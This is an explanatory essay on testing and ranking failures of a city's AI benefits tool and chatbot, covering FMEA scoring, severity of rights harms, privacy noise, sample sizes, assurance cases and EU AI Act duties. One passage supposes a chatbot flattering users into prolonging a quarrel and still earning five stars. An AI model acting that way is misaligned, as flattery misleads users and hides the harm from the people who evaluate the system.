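The city could test its own chatbot by offering it to a random half of new applicants, then comparing everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because applicants who are already in trouble are more likely to ask for help.

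### Values in app reviews

Users post unsolicited complaints every day, so collecting them can be faster than running a trial, which takes weeks. Obie, Hussain and colleagues (2020) searched app reviews for signs that an app had violated its users' values in *A First Look at Human Values-Violation in App Reviews*. They collected up to 2,000 recent reviews of each of 12 apps, including TikTok, Telegram and Minecraft, and kept 22,119 after discarding the shortest.

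They compiled related words for 50 of the 58 human values listed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Their program recorded a violation if at least 5% of the words in a review related to one value and the tone was negative or neutral. It recorded 5,851 violations, which the researchers report as 26.5% of the reviews. Benevolence, which includes helpfulness and honesty, accounted for 35.3% of the violations and self-direction for 25.6%. Tradition and conformity accounted for less than 1% each.

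The researchers checked the program against 709 reviews they had labelled by hand. Of the violations it flagged, 69% were real, and it found 83% of all the real ones. If those rates hold for the whole collection, about 4,000 of the 5,851 flagged violations were real and the program missed about 800, which brings the share down to 22%. The share may be lower still, because 5,851 counts labels and one review can have several.

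The program wrongly counted one review as a violation of obedience because its author, a Minecraft player, mentioned "tamed" parrots that made monster noises. Under helpfulness, it found a review by a disabled driver who couldn't walk far and had hoped a parking app would find a space near a hospital, but the app didn't find one. Reviews like the second make the exercise worthwhile because they describe a failure in enough detail for somebody to test for it.

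Complaints often reveal problems that no designer thought of. A follow-up study, *On the Violation of Honesty in Mobile Apps* (2022), sorted complaints about dishonesty into ten kinds, including unfair cancellation policies and deleted reviews. A tester could check a new app for all ten in an afternoon.

App reviews are poor evidence of how common a problem is. People who write reviews are not a random sample of users, and those who gave up on the app or never noticed the harm may write nothing. The low figure for tradition could mean that the apps respect it, or that the people who care most about it seldom review apps in English. Users may well give five stars to a chatbot that flattered them into prolonging a quarrel. Obie and colleagues say that mining reviews is reactive and should come second to involving people in the design.

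### Society and the environment

A system also affects many people who never use it and so never review it. Some of these effects are easy to measure. The city can meter the electricity its servers use and set a limit of, say, 8,000 kilowatt-hours a year. If the supplier trained one model for twenty cities, somebody has to decide how much of the training energy to count for each. With an agreed rule, two testers should get the same figure.

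Damage to democratic debate is much harder to trace to one system. In *Trustworthy AI and Democracy*, Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) connect the seven requirements with risks to public discourse, institutions and trust. Their framework helps an analyst decide where to look, but they have not yet tested it on real cases. They also state that a claim about cause and effect needs a specific intervention, an outcome, a comparison and defensible assumptions.

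Suppose trust in the city council falls from 52% to 47% in the year after the chatbot's launch. That same year, the council cuts its housing budget and residents use several other chatbots. The city could compare districts that got the chatbot early with those that got it late, but people in both groups follow the same news and talk to one another. An analyst could not confidently attribute any of the five-point drop to the chatbot.

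An analyst can still test for a narrower failure by asking a chatbot a hundred questions about voting deadlines and counting the wrong answers. A wrong deadline is a failure even if nobody can show that it changed an election.

### Who should write the failure statements?

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that AI assistants must respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society, and that the principles for doing so are best understood as the outcome of fair deliberation. This is one reason to let affected people help write the failure statements. Another is that outsiders can misjudge affected people's views. For example, people who didn't receive welfare benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust AI decisions about welfare.

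Suppose the city asks twelve benefit recipients to write a statement for the chatbot, and they agree on this one:

*The arrangement fails if, in any quarter, more than 10 of 100 randomly chosen applicants who asked the chatbot about an appeal say a month later, after an independent adviser has explained their options, that its answer left out something they needed, according to recorded interviews and in the judgement of a panel of benefit recipients.*

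The recipients chose reflective endorsement as the measure, where a supplier would probably have proposed a thumbs-up rate. They thought of the adviser because some of them had once learned about a better option too late.

The objection is that participation does not settle disagreement. Seven of the twelve want the chatbot to warn applicants when an appeal looks weak, and five fear that such warnings will put off people who would have won. A vote gives the city a rule, but it doesn't make the five wrong. Another twelve recipients might have voted the other way. The group also leaves out the caseworkers who have to deal with hopeless appeals and the applicants who wait longer because of them. A trial could show how many good appeals the warnings prevent, but not how many are too many, because, as Mentxaka and colleagues point out, causal evidence can't determine which trade-offs are legitimate.

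The objection is a good reason not to present a panel's vote as everyone's view. But it does little to justify leaving the decision to the supplier, who would face the same disagreement and could settle it without telling anyone. The city can put fewer questions to a vote by letting each user choose matters of taste, such as the chatbot's tone. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI similarly promised users a choice of personalities and said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on the defaults. For rules that affect other people, such as the warnings, the city should publish the minority's reasons next to the limit and review both once it has results.

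It should also decide in advance what happens if the panel rejects the chatbot altogether, as Amsterdam's Participation Council rejected Smart Check.

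## Ranking failures and settling conflicts between requirements

An analysis of the benefits tool finds more failures than the city can fix in a year. The import routine misreads blank rent fields, letters give false reasons, reviewers leave wrong flags in place, and complaints take weeks. The city has to choose what to fix first, and fixing one failure sometimes makes another worse.

### Why the risk priority number misleads

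In FMEA, teams usually rank failures by the risk priority number, the product of the ratings for severity, occurrence and detection. Suppose a failure that could kill somebody is rare and the controls will probably catch it, so the team rates it 10, 2 and 3. A minor annoyance that happens more often and is harder to catch gets 3, 4 and 5. Both products are 60, and 22 other combinations of ratings also give 60.

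The ratings are ranks, which show that one failure is worse than another but not by how much. Wheeler points out in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (2011) that multiplication only makes sense on a scale with equal steps and a true zero, such as weight. If the team wrote 100 instead of 10 for the worst severity, the order of the severity ratings would stay the same, but the deadly failure would score 600 instead of 60.

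The 1,000 possible combinations also produce only 120 different scores. In Wheeler's example from the car industry, a safety hazard that occurs without warning in one vehicle in three scores 360 if engineers have a fairly good chance of catching it at the design stage. An equally common flaw in fit and finish that is impossible to catch also scores 360. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) adds that the scale has gaps and reacts unevenly to small changes. Raising the detection rating by one point adds 81 to the score if severity and occurrence are both 9, but only 4 if both are 2.

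Wheeler would rate a failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5 and write the ratings as a three-digit code, with severity first. Sorting the codes puts deadly failures ahead of annoyances. But it also ranks 511, a disaster that almost never happens and that the controls would catch, above 455, a serious failure that happens constantly and goes unnoticed.

### Action-priority tables

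A joint FMEA handbook from the American car industry body AIAG and its German counterpart, VDA, replaces the risk priority number with an action priority of "high", "medium" or "low" (AIAG, 2019). The team looks up its severity, occurrence and detection ratings in a table to find the priority. Severity has the most influence on the result and detection the least.

According to Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, the team must act when the priority is high or record a strong justification for not acting. It should do one or the other when the priority is medium, and may leave things as they are when it is low. The next table applies Barsalou's version of the priorities to some examples.

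| Failure | Severity, occurrence, detection | Risk priority number | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly, fairly frequent, easy to catch | 10, 6, 2 | 120 | High |
| Barely noticeable, fairly frequent, almost impossible to catch | 2, 6, 10 | 120 | Low |
| Deadly, rare, probably caught | 10, 2, 3 | 60 | Low |
| Minor, occasional, harder to catch | 3, 4, 5 | 60 | Low |
| Blank rent, before the range check | 7, 4, 8 | 224 | High |
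| Blank rent, after the range check | 7, 4, 2 | 56 | Medium |

The new method separates the two failures that score 120 but not the two that score 60. A rare deadly failure stays at low priority as long as the team trusts its controls. A detection rating of 5 would raise the priority to medium, and a 7 would raise it to high, so a team that overrates its controls can fail to act on such a failure.

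The older practice was stricter. According to Quality Digest (2020), a failure with a severity of 9 or 10 required attention regardless of the product of its ratings. The new handbook recommends that management look at such failures only if their priority is high or medium, as Panyukov, Kozlovskii and colleagues (2022) report in *FMEA Risk Analysis on the Basis of Action Priorities*. A benefits office would be sensible to keep the old rule alongside the new table.

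The table does give better advice about the blank rent. The range check only lowers the priority to medium, even though it cuts the risk priority number to a quarter, which makes the problem look solved. To reach "low", the supplier has to correct the import routine itself so that the fault occurs less often.

Barsalou also compared the workload in a simulation with 10,000 random combinations of ratings. About 3,200 had a high priority, while about 5,100 had a risk priority number of at least 100, a threshold that some organisations use. Acting only on high priorities would reduce the work by more than a third, but random ratings can't show whether the remaining work goes to the right failures.

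A table also cannot correct a severity rating that measures harm to the wrong person. If the team rates the stopped payment a 2 based on the harm to the office, the blank rent has a low priority before anyone has fixed anything.

### Severity when rights are at stake

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, including harm to fundamental rights. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found no official method for calculating this risk. Researchers have proposed several ways to rate severity.

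*Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) adopts three criteria from the United Nations' principles on business and human rights: scale (how serious the impact is), scope (how many people it affects), and remediability (whether those people can be restored to a situation equivalent to the one before the impact). It also proposes that a diverse group of affected people take part in the rating. Their participation is especially useful for rating remediability, because a household knows better than the office whether a late payment would repair anything.

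In *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, Malgieri and Santos (2025) object that words such as "gravity" and "magnitude" are too vague to measure anything. The objection applies to the United Nations' criteria, which define scale as "the gravity or seriousness of the impact". Malgieri and Santos contrast a rights-based approach, in which a right is either respected or violated, with a harm-based approach, in which analysts estimate how likely and how severe the damage is. They combine the two by treating interferences as a spectrum, from ordinary social contact to outright violation, and rate each one on several parameters, including how affected people perceive it and what it does to groups and society.

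Their approach can capture failures that a pure harm rating would miss, such as an office's refusal to give reasons to a household that lost no money. It also requires more judgement, so two analysts could place the same refusal at different points on the spectrum.

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implies a severity-first approach, in which the rating also depends on the system's purpose. They warn of "risk hacking" if providers and deployers can choose the method, because a lower risk class means fewer obligations. For example, a city could rate severity for the average applicant, who has savings, rather than for the one who will lose her flat.

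Combining the ratings creates the old problem again. This table uses invented ratings from 1 to 5, where 5 is worst.

| Failure | Scale | Scope | Difficulty of remedy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine households lose their homes after a wrong flag | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| The housing company receives the scores of all 10,000 applicants | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |

The evictions are few, so they get a low rating for scope, which cancels out their seriousness. An average over all 880 wrong flags would also hide them. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) criticises such cumulative indicators for ignoring the specific impact on each right. The city should keep the three ratings separate and treat a 5 for scale or remedy as urgent, even if it affects very few people.

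Whether a harm can be undone may also change with time. The AI Act bars the European Commission from treating harm to fundamental rights as easily reversible when it considers adding a use to the high-risk list. The same 2024 paper finds this rule too rigid because some impacts can be reversed. The stopped payment supports both views. If the office releases the money before the rent is due, the household is back where it started, but after an eviction the same transfer repairs very little. An analyst should therefore rate a three-day stop and a ten-week stop separately.

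### One wrong flag in five families

Suppose a household in group B leaves the rent blank on a paper form and the tool flags it. The household has made no error, but it faces a failure at this stage and every later one.

| Family | What goes wrong | Entry in the failure record |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The import routine stores the blank rent as 9,999 euros | Primary family |
| Fairness | Group B uses more paper forms, so the fault affects it more often | Cross-reference, with a count for each group |
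| Transparency | The letter mentions "housing costs" but not the stored figure | Cross-reference to a separate row on letters |
| Human oversight | The reviewer doesn't recognise the code and lets the flag stand | Cross-reference to a separate row on reviewers' training |
| Accountability | The household gets its payment late, and nobody refunds the landlord's late fee | Cross-reference to a separate row on remedies |

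If the fault causes two wrong flags a week, it causes 104 a year. Five teams that each keep their own list could report 520 failures, although the fault stopped only 104 payments. They could also report none if each team thinks the problem belongs to another.

The fairness team has the most understandable reason for missing the fault. If 40 of the 104 households belong to group A and 64 to group B, the fault affects 0.6% of group A's correct applications and 4% of group B's, about seven times the rate. But the tool's overall false positive rate is still 10% in both groups, so a test of equal error rates doesn't detect the fault.

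Once the supplier corrects the routine, the rates fall to 9.4% in group A and 6% in group B. The tool now fails the test it used to pass, although the correction made nobody worse off. The city should keep the correction and find out what causes the remaining wrong flags in group A. The example is also a reason to count wrong flags by cause as well as by group.

A workable rule is to choose the primary family by the earliest failure whose correction would have prevented the event. Here that failure is in the import routine. The other failures still need their own rows, because an unclear letter or a missing remedy would harm other households even if the routine worked.

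The rule doesn't work when no single part has clearly failed. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed, a database adds his recent messages about deadlines, another company's software classifies this as a crisis, and a formal report goes on file. Different organisations control the parts, and usually none can see the whole chain. Neumann and Singh argue that audits of separate parts miss these combined effects. Here the analyst can choose the family with the most severe effect, probably privacy, and mark the cause as unresolved.

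STPA has a suitable layout for cross-references. In their analysis of image generators, Rismani and colleagues gave each hazard a column and marked every hazard that an unsafe action could lead to. One such action, a team sending its filtering requirements too late, was marked in all three columns, for poor images, harmful content and a lack of diversity. The city can give each event a row and each family a column. It should publish how many events involve each family as well as how many have it as their primary family. If it publishes only the primary-family counts, the supplier's programmer will appear to be responsible for 104 failures and the appeals officer for none.

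### Privacy noise and small groups

Some failures are harder to fix because the remedy breaches another requirement. Differential privacy protects each household by adding random noise, and small groups get as much noise as large ones. Suppose the supplier estimates each group's error rate from noisy counts. The standard method for counts draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of √2/ε. The table shows how far this noise typically shifts the estimated error rate, including for an invented language minority of 50 households within group B.

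| Group | Applications | With an error | True error rate | Typical shift at ε = 1 | Typical shift at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 800 | 10% | 0.02 points | 0.2 points |
| B | 2,000 | 400 | 20% | 0.07 points | 0.7 points |
| Language minority | 50 | 10 | 20% | 2.8 points | 28 points |

At ε = 0.1, the supplier could easily conclude that 48% of the minority's applications contain an error, or that none do. If the tool then wrongly flagged 20% of the minority's correct applications instead of 10%, four more households would lose their payments. Nobody would notice this in the city's total, which would rise from 880 wrong flags to 884.

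A similar problem can arise when a supplier trains a model with differential privacy. The usual method limits how far any one record can change the model and then adds noise, so the model can easily miss a pattern that appears in only a few records. How much accuracy a small group loses depends on the data and the model. The city should therefore ask the supplier for each group's error rates at several values of ε and with no noise added.

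The choice for the noisy counts is fairly easy, and most councils would probably choose ε = 1. Moving from ε = 1 to ε = 0.1 lowers the share of households that a membership test can correctly identify from at most 2.7% to at most 1.1%, at a false positive rate of 1%, but it also makes the estimate for the minority useless. With a minority of five households, the noise would typically shift the estimate by 28 points even at ε = 1, and the supplier would do better not to estimate a separate rate.

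### Fairness tests and sensitive data

Comparing error rates between ethnic groups requires knowing each applicant's group. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examines the conflict this creates between non-discrimination law and data protection law. The original AI Act contained an exception to data protection law for providers of high-risk systems, but not for a city that only uses one.

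The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the exception to deployers and to other AI systems. Its preamble explains that bias can also result from what deployers do, giving risk-scoring tools for public permits as an example. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Subject to other conditions, the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 4a* now lets the city use sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

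| Condition in Article 4a | What it probably means for the city |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job | If a statistics office can compare the groups and return only totals, the city should use that |
| Technical limits on re-use, strong security and documented access | Ethnicity must not appear on the caseworkers' screens |
| No transfer to other parties and no access for them | The city can't send the data to the supplier and has to run the test itself |
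| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever is earlier | Next year's test needs new data |
| Recorded reasons why the data was strictly necessary | An outsider can check the reasoning later |

It is difficult to decide how large a sample is "strictly necessary". If the city collects the ethnicity of 200 correct applicants from each group, it can measure a gap in false positive rates only to within about six percentage points. That is too imprecise for a limit of two points, so a meaningful test needs sensitive data about many more people. Collecting too little data to answer the question would intrude on people's privacy without any benefit. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies asked for a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards, as the National Law Review reports.

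Deleting the data also conflicts with accountability, because nobody can rerun the test afterwards. The city can reduce this conflict by keeping the group totals and the program that calculated them. Article 4a doesn't require deployers to test, so it can't be used to make an unwilling city measure its error rates by ethnicity. Nationality, gender and age are not on the list of specially protected data, so Amsterdam's comparisons by nationality and gender would not have needed the exception, though ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

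### Minimums, weights and recorded reasons

A **fixed minimum** is a limit that no advantage elsewhere can offset. The city might require that ε is at most 1 and that the tool wrongly flags no more than 12% of correct applications in any group. This protects small groups, whose losses are easy to miss in totals. But a limit hides the judgement of whoever chose it, and a tool that barely meets it is rated the same as one that meets it easily. If two minimums can't be met together, the city has to give up the tool or openly relax one of them.

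With **weighted scores**, an analyst rates each option on every requirement, multiplies each rating by that requirement's weight and adds the results. Here are two versions of the tool with invented ratings from 0 to 10.

| Version | Privacy | Accuracy | Fairness | Total with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | Total with weights of 30%, 30% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
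| ε = 1 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6.8 | 7.0 |

Whoever sets the weights can decide which version wins, and a reader who sees only the totals can't tell that this has happened. The weights also imply how much of one household's privacy is worth a given amount of another's income, a judgment few councillors would defend in public. Scores are still useful for testing how much a decision depends on the weights. If one version won under every plausible set of weights, the council could stop arguing about which set to use.

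A **reasoned decision on record** states the options, the evidence and the council's reasons for its choice. Legislators sometimes reason in a similar way. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of the AI Act, which prohibits emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons. A recorded decision can consider facts that no score includes, but it can hide who had the power to insist on an option. Officials can also write a persuasive justification after they have made up their minds, and two cities may decide the same case differently.

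For the benefits office, I would not be the right judge of the limits, but the order is fairly clear.

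## Testing, acceptance and legal compliance

A council that limits wrong flags to, say, 12% of correct applications in any group still has to check that the tool stays within that limit. Small tests provide less evidence of this than most people expect. The council also has to know what the evidence depends on, and someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The EU AI Act regulates parts of this process for high-risk systems.

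### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the supplier corrects the import routine, and a tester runs 300 randomly chosen paper forms through it without a single mistake. The routine could still make mistakes. If it misreads a share p of all forms, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, because a routine with a higher rate would pass this test less than one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to establish the same bound by more than half.

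| Claim about the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10% | 29 | 46 |
| At most 5% | 59 | 93 |
| At most 1% | 299 | 473 |
| At most 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

These figures hold only if the trials are independent. If the tester used 30 forms and copied each one ten times, the 300 results would contain no more information than 30, and the upper bound would be nearly 10%.

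A supplier can also get a clean result by repeating the test until the routine passes. A routine that misreads 1% of forms has about a 5% chance of passing one such test, but about a 50% chance of passing at least one of fourteen. Article 9(8) of the AI Act partly addresses this by requiring tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The city should also ask how many tests the supplier ran.

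Wrong flags are too common for a clean run, so the tester has to measure their rate. Suppose a pilot includes 200 applicants from group B who made no error, and the tool flags 20 of them. The measured false positive rate is 10%, with this margin of error:

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200) ≈ 4 percentage points

The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 14%, so the pilot can't show whether the tool meets a limit of 12%. Narrowing the margin to two points takes about 860 correct applications, and one point takes about 3,460, more than group B submits in two years.

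A limit on the gap between groups is harder to test because both rates are uncertain. To measure the gap to within two percentage points, the city needs about 1,730 correct applications from each group, but group B has only 1,600 a year. Checking all 10,000 applications would give the exact gap for that year, but the caseworkers can check only 1,500. The city would have to pay for extra checks and pool results from several years, and the tool would probably change in that time.

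Random samples are also a poor way to find rare faults. If a fault affects 10 of 10,000 applications, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of missing it. Pan and colleagues recommend **accelerated testing**, which concentrates on conditions where failures are likely or severe. Testers can run many more cases, feed in faulty data or impose difficult conditions, such as a broken connection between two programs. Someone who entered 50 paper forms with blank fields would find the 9999 fault within minutes. But the tester would have chosen those forms for being difficult, so their failure rate would not apply to ordinary applications.

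### Assurance cases

A test result supports a claim only if certain assumptions hold, for example that next year's applicants will resemble those in the pilot. An **assurance case** is a written argument, with supporting evidence, that a claim about a system holds in a stated setting. Engineers have long written such cases for safety. *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to ethical claims and calls it Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance.

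A case breaks a general claim down into more specific ones until evidence can support each of them directly. If only a specialist could see why the evidence supports a claim, the case should explain the connection to lay readers.

Kaas and colleagues illustrate this with a tool that helps clinicians predict the risk of hypertension in patients with type 2 diabetes. The general claim is that the tool is fair, and one supporting claim is that it doesn't discriminate against patients. This is still too vague, so they narrow it to marginalised groups of patients. Meeting records could support a claim about who took part in the design, and test results could support a statistical claim.

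Reviewing the tool's history this way reveals choices that an accuracy figure wouldn't show. The developers used 42,000 of 476,000 patient records and the 20 measurements that appeared most often. Where a value was missing, they filled in the average from other patients. They chose four learning algorithms because these were common in diabetes research, and measured success with a software package's default metrics. Kaas and colleagues don't consider popular methods inherently unfair, but they want the case to justify using them. Filling in averages looks like the most serious problem. If people in some groups see a doctor less often, more of their values will be missing, and the tool will treat them as more typical than they are.

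The case also covers the tool's use. Clinicians who monitor the tool may not be able to see its overall performance, and the work could distract them from their patients. Kaas and colleagues want evidence that a qualified person can start an update, and that suitable thresholds exist for updating or withdrawing the tool.

The study illustrates the method but doesn't test whether writing such a case makes a tool fairer. It reports no error rates by patient group, so it doesn't establish that this tool is fair. Some of its claims also can't be refuted without a defined threshold, such as the claim that an "appropriately diverse" team designed the tool.

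A short case for the benefits tool could start with this claim: *With the current model, threshold and form, the tool flags no more than 15% of correct applications from either group.* The evidence, invented for this example, is a pilot in which the tool flagged 20 of 200 correct applications from each group.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot resembles normal use | The audit office drew the files at random from a year's applications in each group | Next year's applicants will be similar | The draw left out paper forms |
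| The "correct" applications really are correct | Caseworkers checked them without seeing the scores | The applicants' documents are genuine | A second check finds errors in many of them |
| The rate is at most 15% in each group | 20 of 200, a 95% upper bound of about 14% | The applications are independent trials | A larger sample shows a rate clearly above 15% |
| The office uses the version from the pilot | The version log | The log is complete | Stored applications get different scores when the tester runs them again |

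The same pilot could not support a limit of 12%. Even so, the caseworkers would have to check about 470 files, nearly a third of what they can check in a year, to find 200 correct ones in each group.

The last column matters most, because suppliers often write these cases themselves and can choose favourable evidence. If an author can't think of anything that would refute a claim, the claim is probably too vague. Even a sound case for this claim wouldn't show that wrongly flagging 15% of correct applications is acceptable.

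### Monitoring and expiry of evidence

Because evidence applies only to the configuration tested, Pan and colleagues want teams to retest the affected parts after each change. An assurance case can list in advance which changes invalidate which evidence.

| Change | Evidence that expires | Evidence that remains useful |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the model | Error rates; fidelity of the reasons in letters | Results of trial complaints |
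| The manager lowers the threshold | Error rates; waiting times | Calibration of the scores |
| The city changes its housing rules | Decisions on which applications were correct | Tests of the import routine |
| New reviewers start work | Results of the planted flags | The tool's own error rates |

The matching failure statement could read:

*The arrangement fails if the office stops any applicant's payment because of a flag, at any time after a change to the model, threshold or form, before someone has repeated the tests that the change affects, according to the version log and test reports and in the judgement of the city's audit office.*

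Some changes are not announced, so the office also needs monitoring. Suppose the caseworkers check enough random files each month to find 50 correct applications, and they raise an alarm if the tool has flagged 10 or more of them. If the true rate at which the tool flags correct applications stays at 10%, a false alarm occurs about once every three and a half years. If the rate doubles to 20%, the alarm comes after just under two months on average, but a rise to 13% would take about nine months to detect. Lowering the alarm level to nine flags would catch problems sooner but cause a false alarm roughly every seventeen months. The office has to decide whether a delay or a needless investigation is worse.

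Pan and colleagues also suggest checking for changes in the inputs and in how often people override the system. The benefits office could track the share of blank fields and the average rent with almost no effort. It can use these figures to detect a change, but not to tell whether the flags are right.

For failures in use, they recommend a reporting system in which staff record each failure, its cause and the repair, then compare failure rates before and after the repair. The record also has to include how much the system was used. For example, if complaints fell from 18 to 12 a month after a repair while flags fell from 133 to 80, complaints per flag rose from about 14% to 15%, so the drop in complaints would not show that the repair worked.

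As Ferrario explains, the AI Act requires a provider to have a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The rule covers fewer changes than the table above. For example, a supplier could avoid a new assessment by planning for monthly retraining in its first one, but the city's measured error rates would still be out of date after a month.

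Ferrario imagines a hospital whose triage system changes every night for about a month. Its accuracy stays stable, but its explanations become useless to clinicians. The provider insists that it's the same system, while many clinicians want a full reassessment. Ferrario also notes that the Act contains no criterion for deciding whether two stand-alone systems in use at the same time count as the same. A supplier serving twenty cities could therefore present one city's pilot as evidence for all of them. Each city should ask whether its form, threshold and applicants match those in the pilot.

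### What Articles 9 to 15 cover

The European Commission's overview *AI Act* lists certain uses that control access to essential public services as high-risk, so the benefits tool would probably qualify. Articles 9 to 15 of the law contain the main requirements for high-risk systems.

| Article | What it requires | Failure families | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | A process for managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Safety, and others in part | Risks that neither design nor technical information can reduce, such as a shortage of caseworkers |
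| 10 | Suitable data and checks for bias | Fairness and privacy, in part | Unfair appeals, worse service, use of data beyond its purpose |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Accountability, in part | Answers to the household |
| 12 | Automatic event logs | Accountability, in part | Anyone's duty to act on them |
| 13 | Clear information for the deployer | Transparency, in part | The letter to the applicant |
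| 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system | Human oversight, in part | Reviewers' time and motives |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Robustness, and privacy in part | Conditions outside the intended use |

These requirements only partly implement the seven requirements of the 2019 guidelines, although Ferrario writes that they implement all seven. Robustness is the only family they cover more or less completely. They cover safety as far as the provider can influence it, and privacy, fairness, transparency, human oversight and accountability only in part. None of the seven articles deals directly with the environment or democracy. The preamble of the European Union's amending regulation similarly lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks and a lack of transparency as examples of the risks that these requirements address.

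Other laws and other parts of the Act fill some of the gaps. Data protection law covers most privacy failures, and the Act separately requires some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights. An analyst who used only Articles 9 to 15 as a checklist would still miss cases where a household can't get a wrong decision reversed.

### Dates and standards

The amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, mainly postpones these duties and leaves their content almost unchanged. Of the seven articles, it amends only Articles 10 and 11, mostly by moving the rules on sensitive data and letting more companies use simplified documentation.

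| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as public benefits (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in products that EU product law regulates, such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |
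| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

If the office starts using the benefits tool before 2 December 2027 and the supplier doesn't significantly change the tool's design, the office and the supplier both have until August 2030 to comply. A supplier may therefore have a reason to put off a major improvement that would bring the deadline forward.

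In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only given itself more time. She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, but someone who finds them too weak could still agree with her about the delay.

The preamble gives missing standards as one reason for the postponement. A **harmonised standard** is a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard, authorities presume that a system conforming to it meets the corresponding legal requirements (the "presumption of conformity"). Without such a standard, each provider has to work out what "appropriate" accuracy or oversight means.

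The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023 and that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

| Subject | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management in organisations that provide AI systems | Published |
| All other standards requested for high-risk systems | In development |
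| General-purpose AI models | Not yet requested; a code of practice exists but gives no presumption of conformity |

*La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) identifies the published standard as EN 18286:2026. The standard covers quality management, which falls under Article 17, so a supplier that follows it still has no agreed test for bias, oversight or robustness.

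### Who decides that a remaining risk is acceptable?

Article 9(5) requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" without specifying who judges it. In practice, the provider makes this judgment first. Among the uses in Annex III, outside bodies currently assess only biometric systems, so the provider of the benefits tool would assess its own product. Article 9(4) also leaves the provider to find an "appropriate balance" when implementing measures for different requirements.

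The supplier is a sensible choice for the first assessment because it knows the model best. But it doesn't bear the cost of a stopped payment, and a lenient judgement saves it money. Authorities can correct that judgement later, but a household whose payment has stopped can't wait that long. Under the amended Article 77, bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can get the supplier's documentation through the market surveillance authority.

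Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt object that the Act conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. Ferrario mentions their objection but calls the conflation "supposed". The benefits tool shows how the two differ. An expert might accept a false positive rate of 10% because the checks save public money, while applicants have good reason not to trust an office that ignores their complaints. A wrong flag would also pose little risk if the office kept paying during checks, even if the supplier had repeatedly lied about its updates. A conformity assessment can therefore support a claim about risk, but it can't establish that people should trust the office.

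Standards raise a related worry, because a technical committee that chooses a fairness metric also decides who bears the errors. If a standard required equal precision, the version of the tool that wrongly stopped 293 group B payments would meet that requirement, although another version wrongly stopped only 80. Few benefit recipients have the time or money to sit on such a committee. The process is also hard to follow from outside, a concern that has reached the EU's complaints body, the European Ombudsman (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

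The case for standards is still strong. Without them, each supplier makes the same value judgements alone, with even less scrutiny. The preamble to the amending regulation describes a risk of differing interpretations and uneven application across member states, and says standards are expected to lower costs, particularly for small companies. A common method would also let a city compare two suppliers. At present, one supplier could test 50 applicants and another 5,000, and both could report a false positive rate of 10%.

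Standards could reasonably specify how to measure and report a failure, while a publicly accountable body sets the acceptable limit. A standard could require the sample size, the margin of error and the results for each group. The city council would then choose the limit after hearing from benefit recipients, and discrimination law would restrict its choice. The standard would still involve value judgements, because the choice of what to report affects what people notice. Requiring several fairness measures side by side would reduce that influence, though it would make the reports longer.

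Each percentage point on the benefits tool's false positive rate means 88 more households a year have their payments wrongly stopped. Before the pilot starts, the council should publish the highest rate it will accept and its reasons for accepting that many errors.
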